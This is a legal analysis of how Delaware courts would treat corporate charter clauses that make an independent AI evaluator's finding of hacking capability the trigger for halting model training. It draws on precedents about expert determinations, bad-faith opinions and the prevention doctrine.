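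In *Jason Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc*, Zurn (2022) found the clause while preparing for oral argument, after the lawyers on both sides had overlooked it. She wanted to decide whether it covered the dispute, but that required interpreting the agreement, which was the committee's job. She called the problem a "Mobius strip" and paused the case so that the committee could decide. Four months after both sides sent the committee their arguments, the company's lawyer reported that the committee had ruled for the company on every point. The letter gave no reasons, and Zurn dismissed the case a week later.

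The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the committee should decide first, but reversed the dismissal. In *Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc.*, Traynor (2023) treated the clause as an expert determination, although the committee's members had no known legal training and the question was purely legal. He held that a judge must decide such legal questions afresh. The company argued that the court could not intervene even if the committee's reading contradicted clear Delaware law. Traynor rejected this, partly because it would let conflicted directors skew their answers in the company's favour.

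If a charter told the Evaluator to interpret its words, a judge would therefore probably wait for the Evaluator's reading and then review it without deference, even if the charter called that reading "final and binding". The arrangement would still have some effect. Traynor observed that the company would have been "hard pressed" to challenge a decision in Terrell's favour, and a company that had promoted its independent Evaluator to investors would be in a similar position if the Evaluator read "defended" broadly.

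More careful drafting might give the Evaluator's reading greater weight. The ban could apply to any model that "in the Evaluator's professional opinion" can break into "what the Evaluator regards as a defended corporate network". The judge would then ask only what the Evaluator thought, which is a fact, and section 102(d) allows a charter to depend on outside facts. A challenger would reply that the founders had delegated the setting of the rule itself to the Evaluator. I expect a court would accept such delegation more readily for a technical word like "defended" than for the scope of the whole ban, but no Delaware decision settles the question.

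In *Georgia Security*, the court was to settle the legal questions first so that the accountant could base the calculation on the right answers. That order makes more sense for AI testing than the one in *Terrell*, because four months is a long time to wait for a reading of the charter while a company trains a model, and the evaluator would have to repeat a test run on the wrong sort of network.

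### Can the finding bind stockholders who sue?

The Evaluator's factual findings bind stockholders because the clause bans further training only of models that the Evaluator determines to have the capability. If the Evaluator clears a model, a stockholder who thinks it made a mistake has no ban to enforce. If it finds the capability, a stockholder who wants training to continue can't avoid the ban by showing that a better test would have given a different result.

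Delaware courts already treat appraisers' valuations as final. In a 2013 case about housing for the elderly, the judge refused to make his own valuation and wrote that, absent bad faith or similar misconduct, the parties were "stuck with what they bargained for". He thought a valuation by a judge without the appraiser's training would only undercut the parties' decision to use an expert. Under an evaluator clause, rival experts on what an AI model can do would have little to argue about except the evaluator's conduct.

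Most stockholders never negotiated the charter's terms. Terrell argued that it was unconscionable to let the company's own committee judge its contract, and lost, partly because he was a sophisticated director who had signed an 11-page agreement. Someone who bought ten shares through a phone app is in a different position. But that person bought under a publicly filed charter, and the Evaluator, unlike the committee, would be an outsider with no stake in the answer, so an unconscionability argument would probably fail.

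Section 115 is a more serious limit. It covers "internal corporate claims", which include any claim that the General Corporation Law authorises the Court of Chancery to hear. Suits to enforce the charter qualify because section 111 authorises the court to hear them. The charter may require stockholders to bring such claims only in Delaware's courts, but it may not prohibit them from suing there. According to the official summary of the 2015 bill that created the section, a charter therefore cannot send these claims exclusively to arbitration or to another state's courts.

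Under 2025 amendments, the charter may also choose where stockholders bring claims that are not internal but relate to the company's business, such as a federal securities suit accusing the company of misleading investors about its models. Stockholders must still be able to use at least one court in Delaware. Many lawyers read that condition as ruling out mandatory arbitration for these claims too.

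An evaluator clause should survive section 115 because the stockholder can still sue in the Court of Chancery, and the judge still decides the case, taking only one fact from the evaluator. Section 102(d) expressly allows outside determinations, and a judge would read the two sections so that both have some effect. A stockholder's argument that the clause is really arbitration would be much stronger if the charter let the Evaluator decide "all disputes arising under this Article" and order a remedy. That clause would meet the authority test for arbitration and would probably be invalid if it kept stockholders out of court. One litigant's concession, of the kind that decided *Stillfront*, shouldn't make it valid.

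Individual investors can still agree to arbitrate. According to the 2015 summary, the section was not aimed at agreements the stockholder had signed. A venture capital fund could sign a contract to have the Evaluator arbitrate its claims, while everyone else kept the right to go to court.

Founders would also be wise to require suits in Delaware, as section 115 allows. According to a survey that Laster cited in *Penton*, only twenty-four states still distinguish experts from arbitrators, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether federal arbitration law covers expert determinations. A court elsewhere might treat the Evaluator as an arbitrator and refuse to review even its reading of the charter.

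### Who could serve as the Evaluator

METR is an obvious candidate for the outside evaluator. It sometimes states directly whether a model has reached a threshold, as when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's "critical" level for self-improvement. A charter could let METR publish without the developer's approval, but could not give it the staff to test every new model on time.

The UK's AISI has the most relevant practice networks, but its reports only describe what a model did and how far the result can be trusted. If a charter had named AISI as the evaluator, the stockholder would have cited its report on Mythos Preview to argue that the weakly defended networks the model could attack were still defended. The company would have replied that AISI expressly left open whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The judge would have had to interpret the report before applying the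 ban, so naming AISI would not have kept the dispute out of court.

A government institute might also refuse to act for a private company, and its name and mission can change. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A 2024 charter naming either institute would have needed a successor clause by the following year.

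Auditors are more accustomed to giving formal conclusions. Lawmakers in several states, including California and Illinois, have considered independent audits of AI developers. These audits usually check whether a company followed its own safety policy and kept the records it promised. An auditor could truthfully report that the company ran every planned hacking test and still have no view on whether the model could break into a network. Founders who named an auditor would have to separately assign it to assess the model's capabilities, and it would probably need to hire specialists for the testing.

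Security firms that companies pay to attack their own networks may be a better fit for the invented clause, because their clients expect to hear whether the attackers got in. Many of these firms would like AI developers as customers, though, so the charter would need a rule on independence. The contract in *Stillfront* required the two sides to agree later on a recognised accounting firm with no material relationship to either of them or to Kixeye. That approach works when there are plenty of qualified firms, as there are in accounting.

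The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), which analysed *Georgia Security*, advises drafters to state whether the outsider is an expert or an arbitrator, who decides what falls within its authority, which terms it may interpret and what remedies it may grant. An AI evaluator also needs instructions on the form of its answer, because testers tend to report degrees of confidence. The *Penton* contract gave the accountants 45 days to issue a written decision with reasons and set out how to replace them if they could not serve. Founders could copy both terms. They could also tell the Evaluator how sure it must be to answer "yes", and require it to answer "yes", "no" or "not established" for one identified version of the model.

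## When would a court disregard the evaluator's finding, or its silence?

A judge would probably disregard a finding that did not reflect the Evaluator's real opinion, and she would not let the company benefit from a finding the company had distorted by withholding access or misleading the testers. If the Evaluator reaches no conclusion, whether training may continue depends on the wording of the clause. The closest precedents involve deals that depended on the opinion of a law firm or financial adviser.

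### The tax opinion that ended a merger

In September 2015 Energy Transfer Equity (ETE), a pipeline partnership, agreed to acquire Williams, another pipeline company, in a deal that included $6.05 billion in cash. In one step, Williams's assets would pass to ETE in exchange for ETE units, the partnership's equivalent of shares. Both sides wanted to avoid tax on that exchange, so they made the merger conditional on a written opinion from Latham & Watkins, ETE's tax lawyers, that the exchange "should" be tax-free. Tax lawyers use "should" to express more confidence than "more likely than not" but less than "will".

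Energy prices then collapsed, and ETE's units fell to between a third and a half of their earlier value. ETE no longer wanted the deal. In March 2016 its head of tax, Brad Whitehurst, noticed that ETE would pay a fixed $6 billion for a fixed number of shares in the company that was to absorb Williams, and that those shares were now worth about $2 billion. The tax authorities might treat the excess as a disguised payment for Williams's assets, which could lead to a tax bill of around $1 billion. Whitehurst took the problem to Latham, and thirteen days later the firm told ETE it could not give the opinion.

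Williams sued, claiming that Latham was hiding its real view to help its client. The court decided the dispute over the opinion six weeks after the complaint, because either side could abandon the deal after June 28.

Each side called a professor of tax law. Williams's expert, Howard Abrams, testified that no reasonable tax lawyer could accept Latham's theory and that the firm must therefore be acting in bad faith. ETE's expert, Ethan Yale, thought the deal had been flawed from the start and that Latham had studied the law fairly. The law firms disagreed too. Cravath, which advised Williams, was confident that the exchange was tax-free. Gibson Dunn, which also advised Williams, at first found it "tough to get to a should" and later reached a "weak-should". Morgan Lewis, which ETE had hired for a fresh look, would not have given the opinion either, but its reason was different from Latham's,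 and its partner said he had never understood Latham's theory.

Glasscock (2016), in *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.*, did not choose between these views. The parties could have asked a court, an arbitrator or an academic whether the exchange was tax-free, but they had asked for Latham's opinion. He therefore had to decide only whether Latham, applying its own expertise to the facts of the deal, honestly held the view it gave. The spread of opinion hurt Williams's case because it showed that the question was close enough for an honest lawyer to answer either way.

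The judge still examined Latham's conduct with some suspicion, since lawyers tend to respond to their clients' interests. But the firm's lawyers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the question, and their reversal had embarrassed them publicly. He believed the two Latham partners who testified, and he found no evidence that ETE had told the firm what to conclude.

A stockholder's expert who testified only that she disagreed with the Evaluator might likewise persuade the judge only that the question was close. She would have to explain why no competent tester could honestly have reached the Evaluator's finding. Abrams tried this with Latham's opinion and failed, partly because other lawyers had reached the same result by different reasoning. The stockholder would have the same difficulty if a second laboratory had independently found that the model could not break in.

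### What the company owes the Evaluator

Williams also argued that ETE had broken its promise to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the opinion. ETE had not pressed Latham to work with Williams's lawyers, had not negotiated over two restructurings that Cravath proposed, and had announced publicly that Latham could not deliver the opinion. Glasscock accepted that ETE had not acted like an enthusiastic partner, but he ruled for ETE because Williams could not identify anything it could have done to change Latham's mind. Latham had considered both restructurings and concluded that neither would help.

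The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in March 2017 but disagreed with part of this reasoning. *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P.* (Vaughn, 2017) held that the lower court had read the promise too narrowly. A party that promises reasonable efforts must not only avoid obstructing the condition but also take reasonable steps to bring it about, which can include raising a problem with the other side and looking for a solution.

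Vaughn also agreed with Williams about the burden of proof. If Williams showed that ETE had broken its promise, ETE would have to prove that the breach did not contribute materially to Latham's refusal. ETE won anyway, because the trial judge had found that ETE's conduct made no difference to Latham, and Williams had stopped disputing Latham's good faith. Chief Justice Strine dissented and would have sent the case back.

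That burden could decide a case about a capability trigger. Under the evaluator clause, the Evaluator's determination is a condition of the company's duty to stop training. Under the prevention doctrine, a court excuses a condition when the party whose duty depends on it has broken the contract and the breach contributed materially to the condition's failure to occur.

In *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), a private equity firm had agreed to buy a supplier of cake decorations, but the sellers could force the sale only if the lenders had provided their money, which they hadn't. The Court of Chancery found that the buyer's lack of effort had contributed materially to the missing funding, so it excused the condition and ordered the buyer to complete the purchase. A judge could similarly treat the ban on training as in force if the company had prevented the Evaluator from making a finding.

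The doctrine requires a breach, so the charter should oblige the company to take all reasonable steps to help the Evaluator reach a finding. Without such a promise, the stockholder would have to rely on the implied covenant of good faith, which Delaware judges use sparingly.

### Opinions made to order

In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the buyer behaved much worse than ETE. Hexion, a chemical company, had agreed to buy its competitor Huntsman and had no right to withdraw if its financing failed or if the combined company would be insolvent. When Hexion regretted the deal, it hired an adviser to assess the combined company's solvency and knowingly gave the adviser misleading or inaccurate information. The adviser concluded that the company would be insolvent. Hexion should have discussed the problem with Huntsman, but it published the opinion instead, which drove lenders away. The Court of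 Chancery held that Hexion had broken its promise to use its reasonable best efforts to obtain the financing.

An honest adviser can still give a worthless opinion if the information it receives is false. In the Boardwalk Pipeline Partners litigation, the adviser's own honesty was in doubt.

Loews, a conglomerate, created the pipeline partnership Boardwalk in 2005 and sold units to the public, but kept a right to buy those investors out if a change in regulation hurt the business. To exercise that right, Boardwalk's general partner, which Loews controlled, needed a lawyer's opinion that Boardwalk's tax status was reasonably likely to have a "material adverse effect" on the maximum rates its pipelines could charge. In March 2018 the federal energy regulator proposed to stop partnerships like Boardwalk from counting income tax among the costs that determine those rates. Boardwalk's executives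 expected little effect.

Loews asked Mike Rosenwasser, the Baker Botts lawyer who had drafted the buyout clause in 2005. He reasoned that a pipeline's rates depend on its costs, which include the tax allowance, so losing the allowance would lower the rates. He ignored the fact that the maximum rates would change only if someone brought a case before the regulator, which was unlikely. He also ignored the regulator's pending decision on how to treat certain deferred taxes, which could cancel out the reduction.

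Rosenwasser's colleagues saw the difficulties. A partner who specialised in energy regulation repeatedly worried about the deferred taxes, and an outside specialist working for the firm described the rate figures behind the opinion as meaningless. In a draft of April 4, the lawyers assumed that the pipelines would start cases that lowered their own rates. By April 17 they instead assumed that every customer would pay the maximum rate, although they knew most did not. Meanwhile, Boardwalk told the regulator in a public filing that it could not work out the effect on its costs until the rules were final.

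Baker Botts signed the opinion on June 29, and the buyout closed on July 18 for about $1.5 billion. Hours later the regulator issued final rules that did not affect Boardwalk's maximum rates. In an opinion on the Delaware Courts website, the trial judge wrote that Loews had taken advantage of the months of uncertainty to buy the units at a depressed price.

In November 2021, after a four-day trial, that judge, Laster, found that Baker Botts had worked backwards from the result its client wanted. He disbelieved much of Rosenwasser's testimony. The evidence included a partner's note that read "no effect–screw min", where "min" probably meant "minority". He awarded the investors about $690 million.

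The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the award in 2022. The partnership agreement protected a general partner that reasonably relied on professional advice, and the law firm Skadden had advised Boardwalk's general partner that it could reasonably accept Baker Botts's opinion. The justices did not decide whether Baker Botts had acted in good faith. Laster thought, though he was unsure, that their ruling meant nobody had breached the agreement, and he dismissed the remaining claims in 2024.

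In December 2025 three of the five justices held that Laster had misread their earlier decision. Traynor (2025), in *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*, confirmed that the test from *Williams* governs a legal opinion of this kind, and found enough evidence to support Laster's finding of bad faith. Skadden's opinion could not cure the defects in the first opinion, because Skadden had considered only whether the general partner could accept that opinion. The general partner had therefore breached the agreement, although it still owed no damages.

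The ruling revived a claim that Loews had interfered with the investors' contract (Bloomberg Law, *Loews Will Again Face Interference Claim Over Pipeline Buyout*, 2025). The case went back to the Court of Chancery, and no decision on that claim has been found.

The other two justices would have upheld the buyout. Morris James' *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (2026) summarises their view that an opinion was sufficient if the lawyers honestly held it on their own understanding of the clause. They thought Laster had substituted his reading of the clause for the lawyers' and then treated much of the difference as evidence of dishonesty. A judge reviewing an AI evaluation could make a similar mistake by inferring dishonesty from an evaluator's choice of a test she considers poor.

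Most of the warning signs in *Boardwalk* have counterparts in AI testing. An evaluator might point out that a real security team would have noticed the model's attack, but ignore that a real attacker would have allowed the model more attempts. When finalizing its report, it might remove any mention of a network that the model had taken over. Or it might publish a week before better results were due, with no reason to hurry.

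### Mistakes that anyone can see

Some contracts make a specialist's decision final except for "manifest error", so a court can correct only the most obvious of an honest evaluator's mistakes. The contract in *Pazos v. AdaptHealth* provided for review on that basis. In the best-known definition, from the English appeal *Veba Oil v. Petrotrade* (2001), a manifest error is a blunder so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, that nobody could reasonably disagree about it.

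An AI evaluator would make a manifest error if it reported that a model had never broken into a network when its own logs recorded three complete break-ins. Counting cheating attempts as failures would not be a manifest error, since competent testers disagree about how to score them, and neither would stopping after ten attempts. A stockholder relying on this ground would therefore be unlikely to succeed if an expert needed two days to explain the mistake.

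*Veba* also shows that a finding may not bind the parties even if its result is correct. The contract required an inspector to measure the density of a fuel cargo by a named method, but the inspector used a newer, more accurate one. The English court held that the finding was not binding, regardless of how the change had affected the result, because the inspector had departed from its instructions.

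Delaware judges need not follow English decisions, but they too ask whether a specialist has stayed within its task. If a charter named a specific version of a hacking test and the Evaluator used a better one, the company could argue that the finding did not count. Founders can avoid this argument by letting the Evaluator choose its methods in the charter.

### A weaker model or a shorter test

Suppose the company gives the Evaluator three days with the public version of its model, which refuses most hacking requests. The Evaluator honestly reports that the model did not break into the practice network. Because the Evaluator has not found that the model has the capability, a literal reading of the clause lets the company keep training.

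A stockholder would do better to show that the company broke its promise of access than to attack the Evaluator's honesty. The company would then have to prove that the restriction did not contribute materially to the result. In practice, it would have to show that a full test would also have cleared the model.

This burden matters most when the evidence is poor. If the judge thinks it as likely as not that a full test would have produced a positive finding, the company would lose because it has the burden, whereas on the same evidence the stockholder would lose under a bare-fact clause.

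If the saved version of the model still exists, the company's best response would be to let the Evaluator run the full test on it. A judge would probably prefer that to declaring the trigger met by presumption. If the company had deleted the version after the stockholder complained, the judge would have much less reason to avoid the presumption.

A company may set reasonable limits on access, such as requiring the Evaluator to work on the company's secured computers, as it could with a stockholder's expert. It may also point out a flaw in the test, such as a practice server that still had its factory password, even if the Evaluator then changes its mind. Without deciding whether Whitehurst's motives were innocent, Glasscock held that Whitehurst had not broken ETE's promise merely by drawing Latham's attention to the tax problem.

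Secretly supplying a different model would be far more serious. If the company sent an older saved version and described it as the current one, the judge could decide that the Evaluator had made no finding about the model in dispute. That alone would not start the ban, so the stockholder would still need the prevention doctrine, but the breach he had to prove would be unusually clear.

### A new evaluator

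If the charter names the Evaluator, the company cannot replace it without amending the charter. But founders might well let the directors choose a replacement, because testing organisations close, merge and change their work.

The timing of a replacement would then matter. If the old Evaluator had already found that the model had the capability, the ban would be in force, and hiring a new Evaluator would not lift it unless the charter allowed a retest. But if the old Evaluator had only warned the company that it expected to make such a finding, and the directors dismissed the Evaluator the following week, there would be no determination, and the stockholder would argue that the company had prevented one.

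The court would look mainly at the company's reasons. During the *Boardwalk* buyout, Skadden refused to say whether the expected fall in rates was a "material adverse effect". Rosenwasser then took the question to another firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and gave it figures that he wrongly described as falls in revenue. ETE, by contrast, consulted Morgan Lewis but left the decision with Latham. Glasscock took Morgan Lewis's view into account even though the firm's partner regarded himself as Whitehurst's mentor. A company that doubts its Evaluator would be much safer hiring a second one to repeat the work than dismissing the first.

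If the charter allows replacement "for any reason", the company has broken no express term by dismissing the Evaluator. The stockholder could cite *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), in which a partnership's agreement let an independent committee approve a merger with an affiliate. According to the complaint, the general partner chose a committee member who had just left the board of another affiliate and who rejoined that board when the merger closed. The Delaware Supreme Court let a claim that this breached the implied covenant proceed. But the dissenters in *Boardwalk* stressed that the covenant applies only where a contract is silent, and a company could argue that "for any reason" already covers the dismissal. Founders should require the old Evaluator to finish any test it has begun.

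### An evaluator close to the company

The company would normally pay the Evaluator, but payment alone would not invalidate a finding. Williams had agreed to rely on Latham even though it was ETE's own law firm.

Latham's reputation reassured Glasscock, who thought it mattered more to the firm than pleasing one client. That reasoning applies less well to AI testing, because a large law firm has many clients, while an AI evaluator may depend on three or four developers for access to their models and for much of its income. Its reputation among those developers could make it reluctant to stop a training run. Baker Botts also had a reputation to protect, and Laster still found that it had acted in bad faith.

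A close relationship would therefore give a court reason to look carefully at how the Evaluator worked. Laster thought Rosenwasser had a personal incentive because Rosenwasser had drafted the buyout clause and wanted it to do what his client intended. An Evaluator that had designed the company's internal hacking tests might similarly want to show that they were sound.

The stockholder would have an easier case if the charter required the Evaluator to have no material relationship with the company. He could then argue that a disqualified body's finding did not count under the charter, without proving that anyone had been dishonest.

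But discrediting a clearance might not be enough for the stockholder to win. In *Boardwalk*, the general partner needed a valid opinion before it could buy out the investors, so they only had to show that the opinion was invalid. Under the evaluator clause, the company doesn't need the Evaluator's approval to continue training, so disregarding a dishonest clearance would not start the ban. The stockholder would have to prove that the company procured the clearance, or persuade the judge to decide the question herself because the method the founders chose had failed. He would not need that second argument if the charter provided for a substitute evaluator.

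The company could more easily challenge a positive finding that it considered dishonest. If it could show, for example, that the Evaluator's director had decided before testing began to stop the training run, the court would disregard the finding and the ban would no longer apply.

### An evaluator that cannot tell

Inconclusive findings are likely to be common, as METR's doubts about its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Latham's answer was also inconclusive in a sense, because it could not say that the exchange "should" be tax-free but never claimed that the tax authorities would definitely tax it. This let ETE out of the merger because the agreement required a positive opinion.

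The same honest answer from an AI evaluator could permit training under one clause and forbid it under another.

| The company may not further train... | If the Evaluator reports that it cannot tell | If it never reports |
|---|---|---|
| any model that the Evaluator determines can break in | Training may continue | Training may continue |
| any model unless the Evaluator determines that it cannot break in | Training must stop | Training must stop |
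| any model that the Evaluator reports it cannot clear | Training must stop | Training may probably continue |
| any model that the Evaluator determines can break in, or has not ruled on within 60 days | Training must probably stop after 60 days | Training must stop after 60 days |

The invented evaluator clause has the first wording, so the company would be free to train after an inconclusive report and would have little reason to pay for a longer test. A judge who followed *Williams* would not substitute her own view of the model for the missing finding. The stockholder could still win by showing that the company's conduct had caused the uncertainty, or he could try to prove that the Evaluator had reached a conclusion and was hiding it.

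The second wording reverses those incentives. The company would want to give the Evaluator everything it asked for, because training could not continue without clearance. But few honest testers would state that a model "cannot" break into a defended network, since failed attempts don't prove that. An Evaluator afraid of being wrong could stop training indefinitely by declining to answer. After *Williams*, Cleary Gottlieb's *Tax Opinion Closing Conditions in M&A Transactions Following Delaware Litigation* (2017) warned of a similar problem in mergers, where conditions meant to protect the parties from tax risk could make the deal itself riskier. The company could sue and accuse the Evaluator of bad faith, as Williams accused Latham, but it would probably lose if competent testers disagreed about the model.

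Founders who prefer the second wording could name a level of confidence, as tax lawyers do. The charter might allow training if the Evaluator determines that the model "is unlikely to be able to" break in, a finding that an honest tester could sometimes make.

Under the fourth wording, the parties could disagree about the meaning of "ruled". The company would say that "we cannot tell" is a ruling. The stockholder would answer that the founders set a deadline because they wanted a yes or a no, and he would probably be right. The charter could prevent the dispute by stating that an inconclusive report is not a ruling.

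An evaluator may also shut down or refuse to do the work. Contract law sometimes excuses a condition that has become impossible. In the standard example, a builder's payment depends on a certificate from an architect who then dies. The court lets the builder collect without it, because otherwise he would lose his pay for finished work. A stockholder under the first wording has lost nothing comparable, so he would struggle to persuade a judge to impose the ban without a finding. Under the second wording, a company that had spent billions of dollars on a half-trained model would have a better claim to be excused. The judge might still refuse, because the Evaluator's approval was the whole point of the clause, and might instead order the parties to find another evaluator.
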